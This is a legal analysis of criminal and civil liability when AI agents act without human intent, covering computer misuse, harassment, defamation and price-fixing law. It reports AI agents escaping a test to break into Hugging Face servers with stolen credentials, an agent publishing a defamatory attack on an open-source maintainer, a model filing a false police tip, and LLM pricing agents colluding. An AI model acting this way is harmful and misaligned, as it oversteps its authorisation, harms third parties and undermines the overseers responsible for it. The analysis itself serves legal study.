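Even the damage is doubtful under the CFAA, which defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and hire forensic specialists, but those costs count as "loss", which the statute defines separately. A prosecutor could argue that taking control of a server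 impairs its integrity, but clause (a)(2) fits the facts better, since the agents plainly obtained information. That clause also requires intentional access.

A prosecutor might therefore try to rely on the agents' own intent. Above the Law cites Gervais and Nay's functional account of intent and observes that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. That description seems right. According to the complaint in one of the lawsuits, some agents' written reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". But a prosecutor would still have to attribute the agents' intent to the company, and corporate guilt usually depends on an employee having committed the offence. Someone might instead argue that an AI agent is itself a "person" under the CFAA, which defines the term to include any "legal or other entity", but the agent would have no money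 to pay a fine and could not be imprisoned.

Another approach is to describe OpenAI's own intent more broadly, as wanting its agents to break into computers, but this leaves out the lack of authorisation that makes hacking a crime. The approach could draw on the reasoning of the *Quoine* majority, under which a programmer can be responsible for exploiting a type of event that he foresaw, even if he knew nothing about the particular one. But a locksmith who tells apprentices to practise on the locks in the workshop does not intend a burglary next door, even if one of them has wandered off before. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into computers that it had set up for the test, and nothing suggests that it wanted them to enter anyone else's.

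If an engineer had noticed on 11 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and had let them continue because the results were interesting, a jury could more easily conclude that each later entry was intentional, at least on the engineer's part.

### Programs that go where nobody sent them

No court has yet decided how the CFAA applies when an AI system chooses its own target. Cohen and colleagues rely on two older cases, both involving harm the defendant did not want.

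*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned one of the first internet worms. In 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, to show how weak their security was. He had tried to limit the copying but underestimated how fast it would happen, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped working properly. Morris argued that the government had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. The appeals court ruled that only the access had to be intentional, and upheld his conviction.

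Morris didn't pick the computers one by one, and he had probably never heard of many of them, so the case does cover accesses that no human individually chose. But he did choose the kind of access, because he wrote the program to enter computers on which he had no account and released it on purpose. He failed to foresee how many copies it would make.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia considered a remote software update that allegedly damaged the plaintiff's car. The court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent, even though nobody at Porsche wanted the damage. This case is even further from Hugging Face because Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, and because the ruling only decided whether the lawsuit could proceed, so the court had to assume the allegations were true.

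Neither case covers access where the agent chose both the target and the kind of access. *Morris* would probably cover a company that releases an agent on the internet with instructions to break into whatever it can. It would not obviously cover a shop that tells its agent to find a rival's prices, if the agent breaks into the rival's server instead of reading its website. Like the alarm company's sales goal, the shop's instruction can be followed honestly, so the case would depend on whether someone at the shop wanted or expected a break-in.

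### Lawsuits and investigations so far

No criminal charges had followed by mid-October 2026, according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Hugging Face itself could try to sue for compensation under the CFAA, which allows victims to do so if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. Cohen and colleagues suggest that recklessness or foreseeability might support such a claim. But Hugging Face would have to show a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of proving intentional access. The Act's civil provision also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software, though a negligence claim is still available under ordinary tort law.

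On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California law instead. California's computer crime statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. This is easier to satisfy than the federal Act because knowledge is enough and because "causes" covers a company that acts through an agent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

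LASST still has to prove knowledge despite the ban on the autonomy defence, because OpenAI can deny that it knew about the attack without blaming the agents. LASST's best evidence is probably the earlier warnings. If a court combined what different employees knew, as in the *Bank of New England* case, it would find that OpenAI knew before July that its agents were breaking rules inside the test and getting onto the internet. This is close to knowing that the agents would enter other people's computers, but it isn't the same, unless someone at OpenAI already knew of an earlier intrusion elsewhere.

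It is also unclear whether LASST can sue. It brought the claim through California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. LASST says it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident. It is asking for injunctions and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim, as reported, requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.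 It also lists earlier incidents, including ones at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab faces.

Those 80 incidents could matter more in a later case than in this one. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that another organisation in OpenAI's position would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That would help a claimant prove carelessness, and perhaps recklessness, but foreseeability would not make the intrusion intentional.

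### Executive Order 14409 and the British gap

On 2 June 2026, a month before the attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues think the order and the summer's incidents together create a new risk for companies that test AI agents.

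The order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence that Congress defined. The order is also written for cases where a person uses AI as a tool to break in. It mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. That easily describes a criminal who directs an agent at a bank, but it is a stretch to say that OpenAI employed its agents to access Hugging Face's data.

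Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic section 1 offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of real-world cyber harm should also be an offence. But the defendant need not have had any particular computer in mind, so the Act would easily cover someone like Morris.

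Section 3 of the British Act, like the American statute, covers recklessness only about the act's effects. A defendant can be convicted for being reckless about impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knew at the time that the act was unauthorised. A British lab whose agents escaped from a test could truthfully reply that it had authorised only the test.

### When the customer may enter but the customer's agent may not

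The agents clearly lacked permission at Hugging Face, because they used stolen credentials. Whether they had permission was less clear at another target. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left a service on the internet that let anyone run code on it, and the agents did. It is debatable whether using a service that its owner left open to everyone is "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably does not violate the CFAA. Running code on a stranger's machine is more intrusive than reading a page, but neither the service nor the pages required authentication.

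The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is almost entirely about permission. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. The customer may do all of this by hand. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that it had told Perplexity to keep the agent out and that Comet disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same permissions as the customer.

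In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's agent, Comet, entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold later that month, so the agent could keep shopping. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether Perplexity had broken the law.

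Amazon has a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that collected users' messages and contacts from several social networks, and it had their permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures continued. The Ninth Circuit held that its access after the letter was without authorization. The judges compared the company to a man who has a friend's permission to open the friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite that permission.

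That comparison relies heavily on the shotgun. A bank has an obvious reason to exclude an armed man, whereas a shop may want to exclude an AI agent because the agent doesn't look at advertisements. Under *Power Ventures*, the reason seems to make little difference, so a company could turn an ordinary shopping trip into a potential federal offence by sending a letter. It is also hard to distinguish an agent from a browser. Browsers already fill in passwords and addresses automatically, and few people would call a browser that does so a separate visitor. But Amazon has to deal with the consequences when an agent buys the wrong thing, and it can't manage that risk if it doesn't know which visitors are agents.

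Perplexity built Comet's agent to use websites on its customers' behalf. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity kept sending the agent into Amazon accounts after Amazon had refused, so intent is not missing here. Delegation makes the stricter rules relevant because it adds a second visitor, whose permission a court can assess separately from the customer's.

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5051, might make such disputes easier to resolve. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, identify or develop technical standards for delegating consent to an agent, limiting and revoking that consent, and verifying the agent's identity. A customer could then prove what the agent was allowed to do. Websites could also use the standards to recognise and block agents reliably, but the standards alone would not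 settle whether they have the right to do so.

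## Intent and knowledge in harassment, threats and false statements

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer, apparently without being told to by a human. Breaking into computer systems, as agents did at Hugging Face, is usually a crime when a person does it deliberately, but most hurtful messages are lawful. Legislators and judges therefore rely heavily on the sender's state of mind to identify the few unlawful ones, though they have set the required state of mind at very different levels.

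### Three tests for a harmful message

The federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, is the most demanding of the three. A person who torments someone online commits this offence only if they intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to put the victim under surveillance for one of those ends. The offence also requires a course of conduct that makes the victim reasonably fear death or serious injury, or that causes, or could reasonably be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress. A prosecutor has to address purpose again here, because a neighbouring section defines a course of conduct as two or more acts that show "a continuity of purpose".

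The law requires a less culpable state of mind for threats. Billy Counterman, the defendant in the Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, and one told her to die. Colorado convicted him based on how a reasonable person would take the messages. The Court held that the First Amendment also requires the state to show that the sender was at least reckless about whether others would view the messages as threatening violence.

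Whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on what the sender was thinking. An AI agent could therefore send a genuine threat that no human is guilty of making.

The UK's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 has the least demanding mental requirement of these laws. It forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible "knows or ought to know" that it does. A person ought to know if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think so. Harassment of one victim requires conduct on at least two occasions. In *R v Colohan* (2001), the Court of Appeal refused to adjust the reasonable person standard for the defendant's schizophrenia. This standard is close to the one the US Supreme Court rejected in Counterman's case, so an American state could not jail someone for threats under a similar test.

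### What the operator of "MJ Rathbun" ordered and knew

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. He and his colleagues accept new code only if a human who understands it is involved. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he recounts that an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and he closed the request as a matter of routine.

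The agent then researched him and published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, said he was protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It also linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. In a second post, it drew lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised and, according to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), kept submitting code to other projects.

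The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, reply to comments, and blog often about its work and its dealings with other programmers. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After the agent passed on some of the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and did nothing else, and the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

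The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to push back when necessary. It also contained the line "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

All of this comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their role. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The posts were long and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and a troll would have been unlikely to apologise. But no outsider has seen the agent's logs, apart from its public activity on GitHub, where programmers share code.

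No prosecution or lawsuit appears to have followed. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The technology news site Ars Technica retracted its article about the affair. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* links the retraction to quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had reportedly made up.

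### Applying the tests to the attack

If the operator told the truth about wanting bug fixes and an interesting experiment, a federal stalking charge fails. The statute does not cover carelessness, or even recklessness, in running the agent. The agent may well have had functional intent to intimidate, since Shambaugh read the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, but that does not give the operator the same purpose.

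The agent did not threaten violence either, so the recklessness test for threats does not apply. If it had written that it knew where Shambaugh lived and that he would bleed for this, the prosecutor would have to show that the operator had seen a substantial risk of something like that and ignored it. Someone who tells a coding agent to answer its own critics can expect rudeness without seeing a substantial risk of death threats.

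The outcome under the British test is harder to predict. An operator might argue that the agent, not the operator, pursued the course of conduct. English judges have been unsympathetic to a similar argument. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), British Gas kept sending bills to a woman after she had moved to another supplier, and threatened to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, and Lord Justice Jacob pointed out that people had programmed the computer and entered the information.

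Lisa Ferguson had complained to British Gas repeatedly, so the company had enough information for a reasonable person to realise what was happening. The operator had very little before the agent's first post about Shambaugh. Because the reasonable person is assumed to have "the same information" as the operator, an operator who never reads the agent's blog leaves that person with almost nothing to go on. Wilful blindness closes this gap only for operators who already suspect something.

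English courts also reserve the word "harassment" for conduct that is oppressive and unacceptable, and the couple of insulting blog posts here might not meet that standard even if a human had written them.

### An order, a persona or silence

Small changes to the facts can alter the outcome under some tests but not others. The table's threat column assumes that the posts threatened violence, and its British column assumes that they were serious enough to count as harassment.

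| What the operator did | Federal stalking statute | Threats after *Counterman* | UK Act of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave only the instructions the operator admits to | No intent to harass | Probably not reckless | Probably not liable for the first post |
| Ordered the agent to attack Shambaugh | Intent to harass | Reckless if the operator ordered or expected threats | Knew |
| Wrote a persona that humiliates anyone who rejects its code | Probably intent to harass | Reckless if the operator saw that this could include threats | Ought to have known |
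| Read the first post and stayed silent while the agent published more | Probably no intent, though the silence is some evidence of it | Reckless about later threats if the first post contained one | Ought to have known from then on |

An explicit order from the operator is the only change to the facts that would clearly make the Shambaugh case federal stalking, provided that the order led to at least two acts. Shambaugh put the probability of this scenario at 20%. Whether the operator gave such an order is the most important fact in the case, and only the operator's logs could settle it.

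The hostile persona in the table is in effect a conditional order, given by an operator who does not know who the victim will be or whether there will be one. The Supreme Court considered conditional intent in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), and held that a carjacker who would kill only if the driver resisted had the intent to kill or seriously harm that the statute required. By the same reasoning, an operator who sets up an agent to humiliate anyone who rejects its code intends to humiliate that person. A defence lawyer would reply that the carjacker, unlike the operator, had a particular victim in front of him.

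MJ Rathbun's actual persona was much milder than that. "Don't stand down" is a common motivational slogan. It made a quarrel more likely, and Shambaugh thinks the file was "primed for drama", but a person can tell an agent to hold its position without wanting it to hurt anyone. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, they are even weaker evidence of the operator's intent.

An operator's failure to intervene matters most under the British test. Once the operator has read one personal attack, a reasonable person with the same information would expect another, and the second post completes the course of conduct. Under the federal statute, the operator's new knowledge does not amount to intent. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment's outcome to stop it. That may well be reckless, but wanting to see what an agent does next is different from wanting it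 to harass someone. A jury might still infer intent to harass if the operator had watched ten posts go up and cheered the agent on.

### Chatbots as a harasser's tools

Intent was easy to find in the case of James Florence, a Massachusetts man whom federal prosecutors charged under the same stalking statute. In the Justice Department's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), Florence admitted seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. Prosecutors said he programmed chatbots to hold humanlike conversations with strangers on social media. They said he also used generative AI to make pornographic images of his victims, which he posted on websites devoted to shaming women. The Justice Department announced that a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

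Florence cannot have known in advance every sentence his chatbots would write to strangers. That did not help him, because the statute covers using online services with intent to harass and does not require the harasser to choose the words. The chatbots were one of several ways he did this. He also urged human strangers to contact and shame the women, and he did not control what those people wrote either.

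But the prosecutors had a lot of other evidence. Florence had targeted more than a dozen women over 16 years, using over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, and had broken into victims' accounts himself, so nobody could mistake this for an experiment that went wrong. It would be far harder to convict a man who hates his former girlfriend and runs a single agent with instructions to "tell people my side of the breakup," even though he would be just as guilty if he meant it to torment her.

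### When a false statement requires fault

Shambaugh's most natural claim may be for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American law has never required defendants to have written or spoken the words themselves. They are liable if they publish or continue to publish a defamatory statement with the required state of mind, usually at least negligence.

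In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered whether a developer has that state of mind when its chatbot produces a fabricated claim. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

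Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. Her reasons included that Walters had suffered no damage and that Riehl, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. But Walters would have lost on fault alone. He could not show negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and he had not established what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but nobody at OpenAI knew the statement existed.

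Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew ChatGPT produced false statements, but the judge did not think that was enough. In defamation law, a reckless speaker is one who seriously doubts the truth of the particular statement, which is narrower than the *Model Penal Code*'s definition. A developer can be practically certain that its system will defame somebody today without knowing whom, so general knowledge of an error rate is nearly useless to a public figure who sues.

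Shambaugh would have a better case on fault than Walters. A court might well treat him as a private person, in which case he would need to prove only negligence. The operator let an agent write about real people with nobody checking, and told it not to ask. As evidence of care, the operator could cite a line telling the agent not to be an asshole, which is much weaker than OpenAI's years of work on accuracy. The post also reached the public and stayed up after the operator had heard the complaints, and a person can be liable for continuing to publish. The content is a bigger difficulty for Shambaugh, because calling someone insecure is an opinion and only the invented details could be false statements of fact.

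In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) similarly argues that the operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao would often put the main burden on the developer if the system could publish harmful claims about people without a human reviewing them first. That is hard to do here because OpenClaw is free software and the operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), OpenClaw's licence also disclaims liability for everyone in the chain. Shambaugh never agreed to that licence, so it should not bind him, but he would still have to establish whose carelessness caused the post.

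Yao also suggests that courts could draw conclusions against a party that kept poor logs. This would help in a civil claim against an operator who says the logs are gone. It could not help to the same extent in a stalking trial, where the prosecution has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

### Google's summaries as Google's own words

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had argued that users can check the facts and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, although similar arguments had helped OpenAI in Georgia.

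The German ruling treated the statement as Google's own, but that does not mean Google knew or should have known it was false. German law generally allows an injunction against a false and damaging statement without proof of fault, while damages usually require at least negligence. Even if Judge Cason had treated ChatGPT's answer as OpenAI's own words, Walters would still have lost, because he could not prove that any speaker was at fault.

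Schneier supports the German approach. He argues that a company would be liable for mistakes in its summaries if it hired people to write them, and he sees no reason to treat it more leniently for using AI. The comparison is fair, but under American law a newspaper is not liable for every mistake its reporters make about a public figure. Liability also depends on the reporters' state of mind, and an AI system's summary has no reporter whose doubts a claimant could uncover.

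The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender. Canadian defamation law normally presumes that a damaging statement is false and does not require the claimant to prove fault, so not knowing about the summary should help Google much less than it helped OpenAI in Georgia. The case was ongoing in June 2026.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

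In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). It was one of several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's tests and internal work. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

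Pennsylvania has an offence that would fit a human who did this. It covers anyone who pretends to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. A more serious version requires knowing the information is false and intending to implicate someone else, and neither version covers recklessness.

A prosecutor would therefore need a person who knew both that the police were getting a tip and that it was baseless. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip. Showing that staff knew the model sometimes filled in forms on real websites would not be enough, because that falls well short of knowing about a false report to the police. The model may have "known", in a functional sense, that it had no information about any murder, but if it took the website for part of an exercise, it may not have registered that the tip would go to real police.

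Changing the facts helps the prosecutor less here than it did with Shambaugh. An engineer who had typed "send the police a made-up lead" would be guilty. If the engineer instead found the tip in a log the next morning and decided to keep quiet, that silence might waste police time and would be hard to defend, but the offence is making a false report and does not require anyone to withdraw one. The tip was complete once the model had submitted it, whereas an operator who leaves a defamatory post online is still publishing it, and one who leaves a hostile agent running can expect more posts.

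## Agreement between competitors and discriminatory purpose

Two gas stations face each other across a road, and both charge $4.09 a gallon. If the owners agreed on that price over the phone, they committed a crime that can carry a prison sentence. But if one owner raised the price and the other saw the new sign and matched it, they probably did nothing illegal, even though drivers pay the same amount.

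US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. An employer who rejects applicants because they are over 40 breaks a different rule from one whose aptitude test happens to screen out more of them, even if the same people are rejected. In both fields, a company that delegates the decision to an AI agent can cause the harm without anyone there agreeing with a competitor or intending to discriminate.

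### What counts as an agreement

The main US law against price fixing is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that section 1 requires "a meeting of the minds".

Competitors can form an agreement without writing it down or saying it aloud. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the US antitrust agencies have argued that it is enough if someone invites firms to act together and the firms behave as if they had accepted. But matching prices alone are not usually enough. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any explicit deal, as "not in itself unlawful".

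An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, meaning that courts don't examine whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other business agreements, including those between a company and its supplier, under the rule of reason, which requires examining in detail how they affect competition.

Proving purpose may not be enough to establish an agreement between competitors, whereas in spoofing or stalking cases the company's best defence was often that nobody had the required purpose. An owner who tells an AI agent to follow the other station's price up and never start a price war plainly wants high prices, but hasn't agreed anything with anyone. Proving that the agent has functional intent to keep prices high doesn't establish an agreement either, because an agreement requires at least two parties.

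### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Suppose each station makes $1,000 a day at the high price and $600 when they compete. A station that undercuts the other makes $1,500 for one day, until the other retaliates and both drop to $600. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a model of this kind, in which any price cut ends the high prices for good. High prices then last only if each seller is patient enough:

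$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{D - C}{D - N}$$

Here δ is the value the seller places today on a dollar received tomorrow, D is the profit from undercutting, C is the profit at the high price, and N is the profit under competition. For the petrol stations, the threshold is 500/900, so a station that values tomorrow's dollar at more than about 56 cents does better by keeping its price unchanged.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models reach this outcome by themselves. Two agents each priced a product for 300 rounds. Each saw the two agents' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The agents could not contact each other and were not told that their rival was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion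 or retaliation.

Each unit cost $1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged $1.92. GPT-4 agents charged about $1.69 on average when told in their prompt that lower prices bring more sales. They charged substantially more, sometimes above $1.92, when the prompt just repeated the importance of profit. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the second prompt with GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

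Notes about avoiding price wars partly explain the higher prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its prices rose by about four cents. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These effects are small compared with the gap between $1.47 and $1.79, and replacing the notes also removed the rest of what the agent had written, so much of the price elevation remains unexplained.

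Real competitors are rarely identical, though. Keppo and colleagues paired agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 with different kinds of rivals:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that kept adapting | 8% |
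| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size barely mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

The evidence conflicts on whether a company can prevent collusion by telling its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini that instruction, the prices set by two patient agents fell from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it, close to cost. But Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding despite explicit instructions not to. The choice of model or the wording of the instruction may explain the difference. A company that wants to show good faith would therefore need to test its agent as well as instruct it.

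The information an agent receives also affects its prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a more competitive market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and most older pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Models given the full history of both sellers' prices still kept prices high. Prices drifted down towards cost when the models received only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices to try over the next 25 or 50 rounds. In follow-up tests in a less competitive market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most of the changes tested individually.

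A human decides what to show the agent, but letting it see rivals' prices is weak evidence of intent, because shopkeepers have always checked their competitors' prices as an ordinary part of business.

### High prices without a cartel

High prices alone don't show that agents are punishing each other for price cuts. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied simulated markets partway through, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's reaction with what happened in the original. Of nine pricing agents that had received only a prompt, one punished the cut. This agent, GPT-5.2 in the set-up from Fish and colleagues, matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had reached a cartel-like outcome.

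Most of the other high prices came from crude rules. For example, some agents moved closer to or further from the competitive price when the researchers multiplied every amount by ten, which should make no difference to a firm weighing its rival's reaction. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never engaged in one.

Tran and Yu also question part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment. But two firms that care only about today's profit will also follow each other's prices to some extent. An agent that overcharges because it misreads its market isn't meaningfully colluding, and a ban on collusion wouldn't stop it from overcharging.

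### Agents that can write to each other

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents that could message each other agreed to fix prices from the start, although their prompts did not suggest it.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) covers 20 runs with 13 models, which were instructed to run the business profitably. The instructions did not mention collusion. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals in a Vending-Bench evaluation. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

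If two sales managers had exchanged such emails, a prosecutor would have little left to prove. Riemer and colleagues think that emails between two companies' chatbots would also be direct evidence of a conspiracy. One objection is that no human at either company may have read them. Gervais and Nay's point about contracts helps answer it. If a company is bound by a purchase that its software made while nobody was watching, it seems odd to let the company disown a price deal that its software made in the same way. This argument is more persuasive in a civil claim than in a criminal trial.

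Glad argues that intent lies in a person's choice to feed a pricing system and rely on its output, and depends on what that person knew and did with that knowledge. This covers an executive who learns about the emails and leaves the agent running, but whether it covers one who never looks is much less clear. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department had not yet brought a criminal case over a pricing algorithm when Glad spoke.

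### Gibson, RealPage and California's AB 325

The civil cases so far mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed price-recommendation software from Cendyn. The guests originally alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations, but they dropped that claim on appeal, according to the legal publishing site Mondaq. They still argued that the separate licences, taken together, had pushed up room prices.

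The Ninth Circuit rejected the guests' argument in August 2025. It said hotels that agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations would "undoubtedly violate" section 1, but these hotels had each bought the same product independently, and the licences did not restrict how they competed for guests. Under *Gibson*, the guests therefore needed to show an agreement that restrained competition between the hotels. A meeting of minds was not enough, since each hotel plainly had an agreement with Cendyn.

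The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, objected that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), so the ruling stands. Claims that allege an agreement among the competitors themselves can still go ahead. A federal court in Seattle allowed one against the software company Yardi in December 2024.

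RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to landlords, settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The government was concerned that landlords were feeding confidential data into a system that advised their competitors. Under the settlement, RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rental pricing for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, and the settlement needed a judge's approval, according to Newsday.

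These limits apply to RealPage whatever the landlords intended, so the department can enforce them without proving a meeting of minds. But they bind only RealPage, and the department would still have to prove an agreement under section 1 against any other company. The settlement also targets confidential data, whereas the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues kept prices high using only prices that any customer could see.

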